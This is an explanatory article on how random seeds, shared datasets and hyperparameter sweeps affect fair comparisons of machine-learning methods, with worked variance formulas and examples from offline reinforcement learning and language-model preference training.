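# Comparing learning methods fairly: shared datasets, fixed seeds and hyperparameter sweeps

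## Why does the same method score differently each time it is trained?

A controlled comparison of learning methods tests which of two ways of training a model works better, under conditions that rule out other explanations for the result. A learning method is a procedure that turns data into a trained model. It includes the loss function, which is the quantity that training is meant to minimize, and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the loss. Much of what machine-learning researchers claim to know rests on such comparisons. They are harder than they look because training the same method twice on the same data usually produces two different scores. Even two identical methods would therefore usually show a gap, so a researcher who sees one has to work out how much of it reflects a real difference between the methods.

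Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained several classifiers on 4,844 phrases from financial news that human readers had labelled positive, negative or neutral. Two of them, BERT and RoBERTa, are neural networks that have already learned general English from large amounts of text and that researchers then adapt to a particular task. RoBERTa is the later design, and in one published paper it scores 0.0173 higher than BERT on a scale from 0 to 1. Yuan and Zobel trained each network 100 times, changing only the random seed. BERT averaged 88% accuracy and RoBERTa 83%, but scores varied so much between runs that, if they followed a bell curve, someone who trained each network once would have seen RoBERTa win about one time in three.

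A training run is one execution of a method from start to finish, which produces one model and one score. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator and so determines the program's random choices. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. A configuration is one full set of hyperparameter values.

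The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically fall from their average. For $k$ runs with scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and mean $\bar{s}$ it is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i - \bar{s})^2}.$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ across runs was 6.5 percentage points for BERT and 8.3 for RoBERTa. The standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, measures how far the average of $k$ runs typically falls from the average over infinitely many runs. BERT's average over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.65 points; over five runs it would have been 2.9. The squared standard errors of two methods A and B add, so the standard error of the gap between them is $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2/k + \sigma_B^2/k}$. With one run of each network, this is 10.5 points, about twice the apparent gap of 5 points. With 100 runs of each, it is about 1 point, well below the gap.

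Scores do not usually vary this much between runs. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three image classifiers on each of three datasets, 50 times per combination, and found standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.69 points.

### Where the variation enters

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, write a learning method as a function $F_\lambda$ with hyperparameters $\lambda$. It takes a training set $D_{\text{train}}$ and a bundle of random choices $\xi$, and returns a model $g = F_\lambda(D_{\text{train}}, \xi)$. The score is the average result of $g$ on a test set $D_{\text{test}}$. Each of these ingredients could have come out otherwise:

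- The training sample. The examples that a team collected are one draw from all those it could have collected, and another draw gives another model.
- The test sample. A finished model does better on some sets of questions than on others of the same kind.
- Initial weights. Training starts from random numbers, and different starting points lead to different models.
- Data order. The optimizer reads the training examples in small shuffled batches and adjusts the weights after each one, so a new shuffle sends training down a new path.
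- Dropout and augmentation. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step, to stop the network from depending too much on any one part. Augmentation alters the examples at random, for instance by cropping or mirroring a photograph.
- The tuning sweep. Researchers seldom know good hyperparameters in advance, so they try many configurations and keep the one that scores best. Which ones they try is partly chance. Even a regular grid of values depends on where someone happened to place its end points.
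- Numerical noise. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, which makes the result of a sum depend on its order. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in a different order each time. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that effects this small are enough to make two training runs of one configuration end in meaningfully different models.

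The seed determines the initial weights, data order, dropout, augmentation and any random draws in the tuning sweep. Seed variation is the spread of scores when only the seed changes. Sampling variation is the spread that comes from which examples ended up in the training or test data, so changing the seed on a fixed dataset does not reveal it. Some methods have no seed variation. Yuan and Zobel's support vector machine and logistic regression, two older statistical classifiers, had a standard deviation of 0.000 over 100 seeds.

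### Noise from the test set

For the test sample there is a formula, and it needs no experiment. Suppose a model answers a fresh question correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent of one another. Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0. A single answer then has variance $p(1-p)$ (variance is the standard deviation squared), and the sum of $n$ answers has variance $np(1-p)$. Accuracy is that sum divided by $n$, so its variance is $p(1-p)/n$, and

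$$\sigma_{\text{test}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) draws on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions, for a Greek benchmark. For a model that gets half of the GSM8K test questions right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/1319} \approx 0.0138$, or about 1.4 percentage points. At 90% accuracy it drops to 0.8 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. If a model that fails one question of a certain type tends to fail the others too, the real spread is wider than this formula gives.

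This noise attaches to one finished model. As Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out, an error bar of this sort tells a reader nothing about how far the model would move if someone trained it again. Eve and colleagues put the two side by side by splitting the variance of a score $R(g)$:

$$\operatorname{Var}[R(g)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_g\big[\operatorname{Var}[R(g) \mid g]\big]}_{\text{test-set noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_g\big[\mathbb{E}[R(g) \mid g]\big]}_{\text{training instability}}.$$

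Researchers often retrain a network several times on the same training and test split and average the scores. This averages out variation caused by the seed, but it does not remove errors that every run would make on those test questions. A test set that happens to contain many hard questions therefore lowers the score of every run. Eve and colleagues note that repeated runs do not help when a method makes no random choices.

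### Measuring the sources one at a time

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) is the classic attempt to measure the sources separately. It covers five tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining the objects in photographs pixel by pixel, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one text implies another, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. Bouthillier and colleagues used networks that were common at the time, including BERT for both text tasks. For each source of variation inside training, they held everything else fixed and retrained 200 times. The experiments took about eight years of GPU time.

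To vary the data, they used the bootstrap, drawing a training set at random with replacement from the available examples and testing on examples left out of the draw. To vary the tuning sweep, they ran 20 independent sweeps of up to 200 configurations each with each of three search procedures: random search, a grid with slightly shifted end points, and Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to pick the next configuration.

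Resampling the data changed the scores most. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance as resampling, and data order caused about as much as initial weights. The tuning sweep also caused about as much as initial weights, on average. Trying more configurations would probably not have reduced this variance, because the spread between sweeps had mostly stopped changing before the fiftieth trial. The separate variances do not add up to the total, because the sources interact.

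The bootstrap changes the training and test data at once, so "data" here combines two of the sources listed above. On the three classification tasks where Bouthillier and colleagues checked, the spread was close to what the binomial formula predicts from test-set size alone, which suggests that most of it came from the limited test set and much less from the training sample. Every BERT run also began from the same pretrained network, with random starting values only in a small final layer, so the modest effect of initial weights on the text tasks leaves out any variation from training BERT from scratch.

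Bouthillier and colleagues then set the total spread beside the record of published best results. The typical improvement was of about the same size as the spread, and they marked a number of celebrated gains as probably not significant. Most deep-learning papers that repeated their runs at all varied only the initial weights, one of the smaller sources. (The same paper also analyses averaging and decision rules, which bear on how many runs a comparison needs.)

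### Newer measurements

The networks in that study are small and old by today's standards. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) repeated the exercise on image generators, scoring each by the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. FID compares statistical features of 50,000 generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. For the main measurement, they trained one network 25 times and generated ten sets of pictures from each copy. The 250 scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation of FID was 0.137 when they redrew pictures from a fixed network and 0.438, more than three times as large, when they retrained it. Papers in this field usually print error bars that come from redrawing.

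Researchers can also vary one source of randomness at a time. Some image generators have an additional source because their loss function adds fresh random noise to the training images at every step.

| What changed between training runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Initial weights, data order and training noise | 0.438 |
| Training noise only | 0.336 |
| Initial weights only | 0.294 |
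| Data order only | 0.221 |
| Nothing (identical seeds) | 0.047 |

The variances of the three single sources sum to about 0.25, against 0.19 when all three varied together, so the sources overlap here too. Dufour and colleagues trained on the same photographs throughout, so their experiment could not test the main 2021 result, that the data matter most.

In language models, the effects of the different sources of variation overlap even more. For the final loss of a model with 300 million weights, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. Either source alone produced nearly the whole spread. Each figure comes from five models, so the differences between the three are well within what chance would produce. Such measurements are scarce for large language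 models because each run is so expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses the fluctuation between the last few saved versions of a single run as a cheaper substitute.

Recent results disagree on how much variation the data causes compared with other sources. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), changing which examples the model trained and tested on gave a standard deviation of 0.012, against 0.005 for changing the order of the batches. That agrees with the 2021 ranking, but the larger figure comes from only three divisions of the data. Yuan and Zobel found that the seed caused more variation than the test data. Changing the seed gave BERT's and RoBERTa's sentiment accuracy standard deviations of 6.5 and 8.3 points, while resampling the test set gave 0.5 and 1.0.

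Failed runs probably account for much of that contrast. Yuan and Zobel used the same settings for all the networks on each task instead of tuning each one. On a yes-or-no question task where 59% of the answers are "yes", BERT and RoBERTa averaged only 64%, so many runs may have learned little more than to favour the more common answer. T5, another pretrained network, scored consistently on the same task, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Eve and colleagues also saw occasional failed runs, in a multilingual relative of RoBERTa that usually beat BERT on single runs but had a lower average. Test-set size matters too, because the binomial term shrinks as the test set grows, while seed variation does not necessarily shrink.

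Numerical noise varies most from case to case. Bouthillier and colleagues measured it only on outlining objects, because they could not make that program produce exactly the same result each time. Dufour and colleagues retrained their image generator 24 times with identical seeds. The copies' weights differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size, but FID barely changed. *GSLM2* (2026), on models of spoken language, found that the remaining variance was less than a tenth of the variance from reseeding the language model's training.

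In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained a program that learns by trial and error to pick Taiwanese shares. Five runs with the same seed on the same device ended anywhere from 83 points behind a market benchmark to 307 points ahead of it, a range 70% as wide as that of 100 different seeds. Lin and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism, which they did not measure. The program holds only its 15 top-rated shares, so a difference in the last digits of a rating can change what it buys, and it then learns from the results of the changed purchase. Share returns also magnify small differences, which makes the score itself noisy.

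Changing the machine or software can also change a method's score. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) compares models trained with the same code and seeds on a GPU and on a laptop, under different releases of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. For one type of network, accuracy shifted by 0.59 to 0.89 points on average, about half the expected difference between two unrelated seeds. PyTorch's own guidance, *Reproducibility* (2026), does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds.

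Researchers use three practices to keep this variation from deciding a comparison. They train every method on the same fixed dataset, built in advance, so that no method gains from different data. They fix and report the random seeds, so that a run makes the same random choices each time and other people can repeat it. They also sweep the hyperparameters, training each method under many configurations, so that a method does not lose just because of badly chosen settings.

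## What does training every method on one shared dataset remove, and what does it leave?

Offline reinforcement learning shows well what a shared dataset achieves, because researchers in that field first worked without shared datasets and then adopted them.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward, called the return. Its rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. An online method collects its own experience by acting and adjusts its policy based on the results. An offline method learns only from stored records of actions that some other policy took, which helps where trial and error would be dangerous or slow, as in medicine. Because the records exist before training starts, a researcher can train any number of offline methods on the same ones.

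### From private datasets to D4RL and Minari

Most early papers on offline learning used their own data, and *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists the ways researchers generated it. Some stored everything that an online learner had seen during training. Others ran a finished policy with some random actions mixed in, or combined an expert's records with those of a policy that acted at random. Researchers also disagreed about whether records from many policies or from one came closer to practice. The choice of data mattered, since replacing an expert with a noisier one changed how the compared methods performed.

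*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) supplies common datasets. Each task pairs a fixed set of records, typically a million steps long, with a simulator that scores the finished policy. Several tasks use the same simulator with different records. For three simulated walking and running robots, the "medium" records come from a policy whose training stopped early, and the "random" records come from an untrained one. Other tasks use records from human demonstrations or hand-written controllers. Scores run roughly from 0, for a policy that acts at random, to 100, for an expert.

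Fixing the data in advance also keeps researchers from adjusting it once they know which method benefits. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) gave this reason in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* for freezing about 3,000 recordings of a physical robot arm before comparing four methods on them.

D4RL depended on versions of a physics simulator that nobody maintains any more. The Farama Foundation now hosts a rebuilt version in Minari, a library of 338 datasets. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (*Minari*, 2026) followed the original procedures, but the simulators had changed and the new records are not identical to the old. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, and AWAC, which gives more weight to recorded actions it estimates to be good, both scored higher on the new data for a four-legged robot in a maze, especially in the large mazes.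 A researcher who copies an old D4RL score into a table of Minari results is therefore comparing methods on two different datasets with the same name.

### Splitting a score into four parts

A simple model shows what sharing the data does. Write the score of method $m$ on dataset $d$ with seed $s$ as

$$Y_{mds} = \mu_m + \delta_d + \gamma_{md} + \varepsilon_{mds}.$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the method's average score over all datasets of some kind. The dataset effect $\delta_d$ is how much dataset $d$ raises or lowers every method's score, for instance because its records are unusually good. The method-by-dataset interaction $\gamma_{md}$ is the part of the score that comes from dataset $d$ suiting method $m$ more than it suits other methods. The seed effect $\varepsilon_{mds}$ is the part that comes from random choices within a training run.

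Suppose that A and B train on the same dataset. Subtracting their scores gives

$$Y_{Ad} - Y_{Bd} = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\gamma_{Ad} - \gamma_{Bd}) + (\varepsilon_{Ad} - \varepsilon_{Bd}).$$

The dataset effect appears in both scores and cancels. The interaction differs between the methods, so it stays.

Suppose the dataset effect has a standard deviation of 3 points, the interaction between method and dataset and the seed effect have 1 point each, and all are independent. With separate datasets, each score has a variance of $9 + 1 + 1 = 11$, so the gap between two methods has a variance of 22 and a standard deviation of 4.7. With one shared dataset, the dataset effect cancels and the variance of the gap is $2(1 + 1) = 4$. Averaging ten seeds per method on that dataset divides only the seed variance by ten, which leaves $2(1 + 0.1) = 2.2$. Averaging over ten shared datasets with one seed each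 divides both the interaction and seed variances by ten, which leaves 0.4.

| Design | Runs per method | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that B comes out ahead if A is truly 2 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate datasets, one seed | 1 | 4.7 | 34% |
| One shared dataset, one seed | 1 | 2.0 | 16% |
| One shared dataset, ten seeds | 10 | 1.5 | 9% |
| Ten shared datasets, one seed each | 10 | 0.63 | 0.1% |

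The last two designs need the same number of training runs, yet one is more than twice as precise. More seeds on a single dataset can never bring the standard deviation below $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$, because every run meets the same interaction. Bouthillier and colleagues give a general form of this limit. If $k$ measurements each have variance $v$, and sharing some fixed condition gives them an average correlation $\rho$, their mean has variance

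$$\frac{v}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho v.$$

Only the first term shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. In the example, $v = 4$, and $\rho = 0.5$ because half the variance of each gap is interaction. With $k = 10$, the result is 2.2 again.

In the model, the two methods' interactions with the dataset are unrelated. But closely related methods tend to do well or badly on the same datasets, so part of their interactions cancels too, which makes a shared dataset more helpful. Using the same seed for both methods may also cancel part of the seed effect, if the seed affects both alike.

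### "Better on this dataset" and "better on data of this kind"

The table measures error around $\mu_A - \mu_B$, A's average advantage on data of a certain kind. Someone who cares about one particular dataset wants to know $(\mu_A + \gamma_{Ad}) - (\mu_B + \gamma_{Bd})$, so the interaction is part of the answer and only the seed effect is noise. Ten seeds per method give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.45$ for the estimated difference. The same twenty training runs therefore estimate A's advantage on this dataset more than three times as precisely as its average advantage on data of this kind. An error bar computed from the seeds alone shows the 0.45, and many readers will apply it to A's average advantage.

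Often it is enough to know which method is better on one dataset. A hospital that will train its final policy on its own records only has to choose a method for those records. One dataset is also enough to refute the claim that a method always wins, or to check that a new implementation works. Younis and colleagues present their scores as sanity checks that standard methods can learn from the regenerated data. A paper that recommends a new method for other data has to support a broader claim, and for that the number of datasets matters more than the number of seeds.

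### How large the interaction can be

The Minari scores contain a striking case. Two of the datasets concern the same task, in which a simulated robot hand hammers in a nail. One holds human demonstrations. The other mixes such demonstrations with records from a policy trained to imitate them. Younis and colleagues trained AWAC and IQL, another offline method, on both:

| Training records | AWAC | IQL | AWAC minus IQL |
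|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 27.6 | 11.6 | +16.0 |
| Demonstrations and imitations | 6.5 | 27.6 | −21.1 |

IQL leads by more than 20 points on one dataset and trails by more than 15 on the other, which averages to a lead of about 2.6 points. Some of this difference between datasets is probably seed noise, because each score is a mean over only three seeds and each run contributes the best model saved during training. A paper that used only one of these datasets could have reported a large win for either method, depending on the dataset, even though both methods were trained on the same data.

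*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested whether such reversals follow a pattern. It used six simple simulated environments and five ways of collecting records, with each combination repeated five times to give 150 datasets. It trained nine methods on every dataset with five seeds, for a total of 6,750 runs. It described each dataset by the average return in its records and by its coverage, meaning how many different combinations of situation and action it contains.

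Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded behaviour, did well only where the recorded returns were high. Methods based on DQN, which estimate the value of each possible action and pick the highest, needed wide coverage. When an action is missing from the records, its estimated value is a guess, and picking the highest estimate favours guesses that are too high. Methods that keep their policy close to the recorded behaviour did well when either the returns or the coverage was high. *Interpretable performance analysis towards offline reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a similar split, in which methods inclined to explore did better on low-quality data and methods inclined to exploit what they had seen did better on high-quality data. *Importance of Empirical Sample Complexity Analysis for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the best method could also change as the training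 set shrank.

These patterns complicate the advice to use ten datasets, because the figure of 0.63 assumes that the ten are drawn at random from the kind of data the claim is about. If all ten contain expert records, behaviour cloning will look strong against DQN on every one, and the small standard deviation will apply only to expert records.

### A shared preference dataset for language models

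Developers of language models use shared datasets in a similar way. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and one as rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The pairs exist before training, so the model does not have to generate answers during training. Published sets of such pairs include TuluDPO and UltraFeedback.

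Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, kept the method (DPO) and all training settings fixed and varied the dataset. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights separately on each of five published datasets and averaged its results over 14 benchmarks. The average was 50.1 before this training, 54.0 after training on TuluDPO and 50.2 after training on a programming dataset. Two teams using DPO could therefore have ended up 3.8 points apart just by picking different data, a large gap for anyone trying to tell whether a new loss function improves on DPO.

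The effect of a dataset also depended on the starting model. The programming set cut the Llama model's score on a test of school science questions from 55.0 to 45.1, but barely changed the score of a Qwen model of similar size (59.6 against 59.2). When a comparison of loss functions uses one preference dataset and one starting model, either choice can therefore favour one of the methods.

Training every method on one dataset also exposes them all to the same labeling errors. Djuhera and colleagues scored every answer with a separate model trained to predict human preferences. In four of the five sets, that model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements may be errors by the scoring model. If many are wrong labels, their effect cancels out of a comparison only to the extent that they hurt all methods equally. A loss function that is less sensitive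 to wrong labels would win on such a set and might lose its lead on a cleaner one.

### 540 candidates and one division of the data

*Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly a comparison on shared data can go when there is little data. It compares 540 combinations of algorithm and settings on records of 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In the simplest procedure, every combination trains on a random half of the patients, the other half is used to estimate how good each resulting policy is, and the combination with the best estimate is selected. All the combinations share the same two halves, so the comparison meets the usual standard of fairness.

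For most of the six candidates that Nie and colleagues plotted, the quality of the policy varied greatly with which patients were in the training half, and the estimates from the other half also varied widely. They then ran the whole selection 500 times. With a single division, selection was close to picking at random from the 540 candidates, and many of the selected candidates were poor. Averaging each candidate's estimates over five random divisions selected good candidates much more often. After retraining on all 1,000 patients, the candidates selected this way had an average return of 6.75, compared with 2.40 for those selected using two divisions. The optimum was 7.86.

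Nie and colleagues attribute the failures to the rarity of good outcomes in the records. Suppose only three patients in the dataset did very well. A random even split puts all three in the same half about one time in four. If they all land in the training half, the other half has no evidence that a policy which learned from them is good. If they all land in the other half, no candidate can learn from them. Nie and colleagues also prove that, for some decision problems, a single split has a substantial chance of picking the wrong candidate, while the probability of picking the right one approaches 1 as results are averaged over more splits.

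Some of this noise would not arise with D4RL, where a simulator scores each policy. A hospital cannot try out 540 policies on its patients, so Nie and colleagues estimated each policy's value from old records, which is much less reliable. The training half probably mattered too. When they resampled only the evaluation half and kept the same training half for every candidate, they did not get good choices either, although they suspect that the rule they used there was too cautious. The advantage of five divisions shrank as the number of patients grew, but remained at 5,000 patients.

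### Methods that a fixed dataset favours or excludes

Some policy collected the shared dataset, so a method that would act much like that policy has plenty of evidence about its own choices, while a method that would act differently has to guess. Fu and colleagues found that the methods they tested did best on data from policies trained by reinforcement learning, and had more trouble with human demonstrations and undirected wandering through mazes. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, also found that the leading method changed with who or what had produced the data. Both results show that the collector matters, but neither isolates the effect of resemblance between collector and learner, because datasets from different collectors also differ in quality, coverage and size. Isolating it would take a crossed design, in which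 the policies of several methods each collect a dataset of similar quality and every method then trains on all of them.

Online methods gather their own data, and deciding what to try next is part of how they learn. A fixed dataset removes that part, so they cannot take part on equal terms. Fu and colleagues included an online method, soft actor-critic, as a reference and let it collect as much data as the offline methods were given. They expected it to win in most settings. Many offline methods beat it on the robot-hand and four-legged-maze tasks, where rewards are so rare that a learner starting from nothing seldom finds one. That result depends on both how well a method learns from records and how well it finds useful experience. The same problem arises with language models. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains on answers that the model generates during training, so a comparison with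 DPO can use the same starting model and preference pairs for both methods, but not the same answers.

Repeated use also makes a shared dataset less reliable for comparing methods. Suppose researchers try 20 variants of a method that are all equally good on average, and the interaction again has a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points higher on the shared dataset than a typical variant. More seeds will confirm this lead, because it is real on that dataset, but it will disappear on the next one. The same selection happens across a field when many groups publish whatever scores best on one benchmark.

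For offline learning, the evidence of such wear is indirect. Fu and colleagues noted that methods did best on the kind of data that earlier papers had used for testing, though that kind may simply be easier. D4RL's original tasks later became saturated, which Omi and colleagues give as the reason for its successor, D5RL, but scores also crowd together at the top when methods really improve. Fu and colleagues had tried to limit the problem by using some tasks to choose hyperparameters and others for the final scores. Younis and colleagues took tuned settings unchanged from an existing code library. They reported the best saved model from each run, because some methods can break down late in training and the last model then understates the performance they reached. They call the resulting scores optimistic and advise comparing them only with scores computed the same way.

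### Fixed or resampled splits

Most benchmarks come with one split into training and test data that everyone uses. The main argument for this is that all methods should face the same examples. A fixed split also lets readers compare this year's result with one from five years ago without retraining anything, and it lets the benchmark's builders put great care into a single test set.

Bouthillier and colleagues accept the argument for equal treatment but say that it is not enough. Researchers want to compare performance on the whole population that the examples came from, and any one test set is a small and arbitrary sample of it. They recommend drawing many random divisions of the data and training on each. In one experiment, they chose hyperparameters once and then retrained up to 100 times. When only the initial weights varied, the average over 100 runs was at best about as precise as the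 average over two complete repetitions of the whole procedure, tuning included. When only the division of the data varied, it was as precise as the average over between two and ten complete repetitions.

A researcher can treat methods equally by drawing ten divisions and giving all ten to every method, which cancels the dataset effect within each pair and averages the interaction over ten draws. The stronger objections to resampling are practical. It multiplies the computation needed for training, and it cannot help rank finished models that nobody can retrain, a case Bouthillier and colleagues exclude from their analysis. The divisions also overlap because they all come from one pool, so ten of them carry less information than ten independent datasets. Cutting the pool into more separate pieces does not solve this. Nie and colleagues found that five-fold cross-validation, which tests on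 a different fifth of the records each time, chose poor policies because each test portion was too small.

Resampling also adds no new data. A thousand random splits of one "medium" D4RL dataset all contain records from the same half-trained policy, so they cannot remove any advantage a method gets from that policy's behavior. For a claim about a method, shared random splits are better than a fixed test set wherever retraining is practical, and several independently collected datasets are better still. A fixed test set remains the sensible choice for ranking finished models and for keeping scores comparable over the years.

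## What does fixing the random seed achieve?

Researchers fix random seeds for three purposes, though the code that sets the seed looks much the same for each. Some fix one seed so that they can repeat a run exactly. Some write down a list of seeds before the experiment and average over all of them, so that nobody can pick the best runs afterwards. Others give two methods the same seed, so that random variation shared by both runs cancels when they subtract one score from the other.

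Researchers often fix or vary seeds without considering what conclusions this supports. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) sorted 85 articles on language processing by how they used seeds. Of these, 24 used a single fixed seed for every run, and another 24 compared methods by varying only the seed. Bethard calls both practices risky.

### One seed gives one draw

A random number generator is a fixed calculation, so it always produces the same sequence of numbers from the same seed. A fixed seed therefore lets a researcher trace an odd result to its cause, or check that a change meant only to speed up the code has not affected the results.

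One run is not enough to estimate how much the score varies between seeds. The formula for the standard deviation across $k$ runs divides by $k-1$, which is zero for a single run. Repeating the run with the same seed does not help, because it gives the same score each time.

Choosing a favourable seed can also make a method look better than it is. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using a different seed for each 30-second run. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% with the worst seed to 90.83% with the best. Computer-vision researchers widely treat a gap of that size as a real improvement, but here every run used the same method.

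Few people would try 10,000 seeds, but even a short search raises the best score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.35 points here, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 above, or 0.58 points. Longer training raised the average to 90.70%, but the standard deviation was still 0.20. Picard also adapted three pretrained networks to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with 50 seeds each. The standard deviation fell to about 0.1, and the best and worst seeds were 0.4 to 0.5 points apart. Those runs all started from the same pretrained weights, so they probably understate the variation.

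Picard's main worry is that researchers search for lucky random choices without intending to. Each adjustment to the code brings a new set of random choices, even when the adjustment does nothing, and the researcher keeps whichever version scores best. Reviewers who prefer high scores then select among thousands of submissions. Picard suspects that many published results are overstated as a result, but the experiment shows only that lucky seeds exist and didn't measure how often papers benefit from them. The classifier in the experiment was also only about as accurate as good networks of 2016.

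### Declaring the seeds before the runs

In *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, Williams and Schuler (2026) describe a statistician whose plan for a drug trial specifies a machine-learning method. The analysis finds no effect. The statistician reruns it with a new seed, finds a significant effect and submits that result. Rerunning the submitted analysis with the reported seed could give the same significant effect, so a check of repeatability would not catch the problem, but a list of seeds fixed in advance would.

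Williams and Schuler propose making the choice of seed matter less. They call a method seed-stable if two random seeds give predictions that differ by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $\delta$:

$$\Pr_{s,s'}\big(|F(D,s)(x) - F(D,s')(x)| \ge \epsilon\big) \le \delta.$$

Here $F(D,s)(x)$ is the prediction for case $x$ after training on data $D$ with seed $s$. Averaging enough models, each trained on a random part of the data with its own seed, guarantees this for any method whose predictions are bounded. For predictions between 0 and 1, 320 models are enough to keep the chance of a difference of 0.1 or more below 10% on one test case. But the average of 320 models is a different learning method from a single model, so the guarantee doesn't show which of two methods is better when each trains only one model.

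A good declaration of seeds covers tuning as well as the final runs. In *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), a study of trial-and-error learning, a plan file listed 30 seeds before the runs began, three from a pilot and 27 drawn by a stated rule. The program stopped if anyone changed the plan. In a follow-up experiment, Reveron-Fonseca chose learning rates on three separate seeds and left those seeds out of every evaluation.

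In *LRT-Diffusion*, Sun and Cheng (2026) took a more common approach. They compared ways of steering a policy on D4RL data, using ten seeds per setting, and reported each method at the setting with the highest average over those same ten seeds. On one hopping-robot dataset, their combined method averaged a return of 366 and its rival 363, with standard deviations of 28 and 34. The combined method was tuned over 25 settings and the rival over five. If all settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 25 averages would exceed the best of five by about 7 points through luck alone. Shared seeds make the errors less independent and so reduce this advantage, but the larger search could still easily produce a 3-point gap.

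Bethard allows someone who wants one good model to treat the seed as another hyperparameter, trying several and keeping the one that does best on validation data (examples held back for making choices). Test examples that played no part in the choice still give a fair score for that model. But the score no longer describes a typical run of the method, and a rival method needs the same number of attempts. Bethard objects to comparisons that vary only the seed, because they cover only a small part of the range of models a method can produce. An average over declared seeds describes a method at one configuration on one dataset.

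### What pairing by seed does to the variance

Suppose a researcher trains methods A and B with $n$ seeds each, and seed $i$ gives scores $A_i$ and $B_i$. With separate seeds for the two methods, the scores are independent and the variance of the average difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{ind}}) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{n}.$$

If both methods use the same $n$ seeds, the researcher can subtract within each pair, $D_i = A_i - B_i$. Write $a$ and $b$ for how far the two scores in a pair lie from their own averages. The squared deviation of the difference is $(a-b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab$. Its average is $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$, because the covariance is the average of $ab$. Averaging over $n$ independent pairs divides this by $n$:

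$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{pair}}) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{ind}}) - \frac{2}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance is positive when seeds that help one method also tend to help the other. If both methods have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their scores have correlation $\rho$, the paired variance is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of runs, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it as much as using ten times as many runs.

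Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this in a simulated economy where 100 households learn how much to work and save while a government learns how to tax them. The experiment compared a government that could also pay everyone a basic income with one that could not. Sharma trained both versions with the same 22 seeds, 44 runs in all, for each of three government objectives. The correlation between the paired outcomes ran from 0.68 to 0.99. For wealth inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient (0 when everyone has the same wealth, close to 1 when one household has nearly all of it), the results were:

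| Government's objective | Correlation | Change in Gini with basic income | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise output | 0.68 | −0.024 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 |
| Reduce inequality | 0.91 | −0.034 | −0.049 to −0.019 | −0.081 to 0.013 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |

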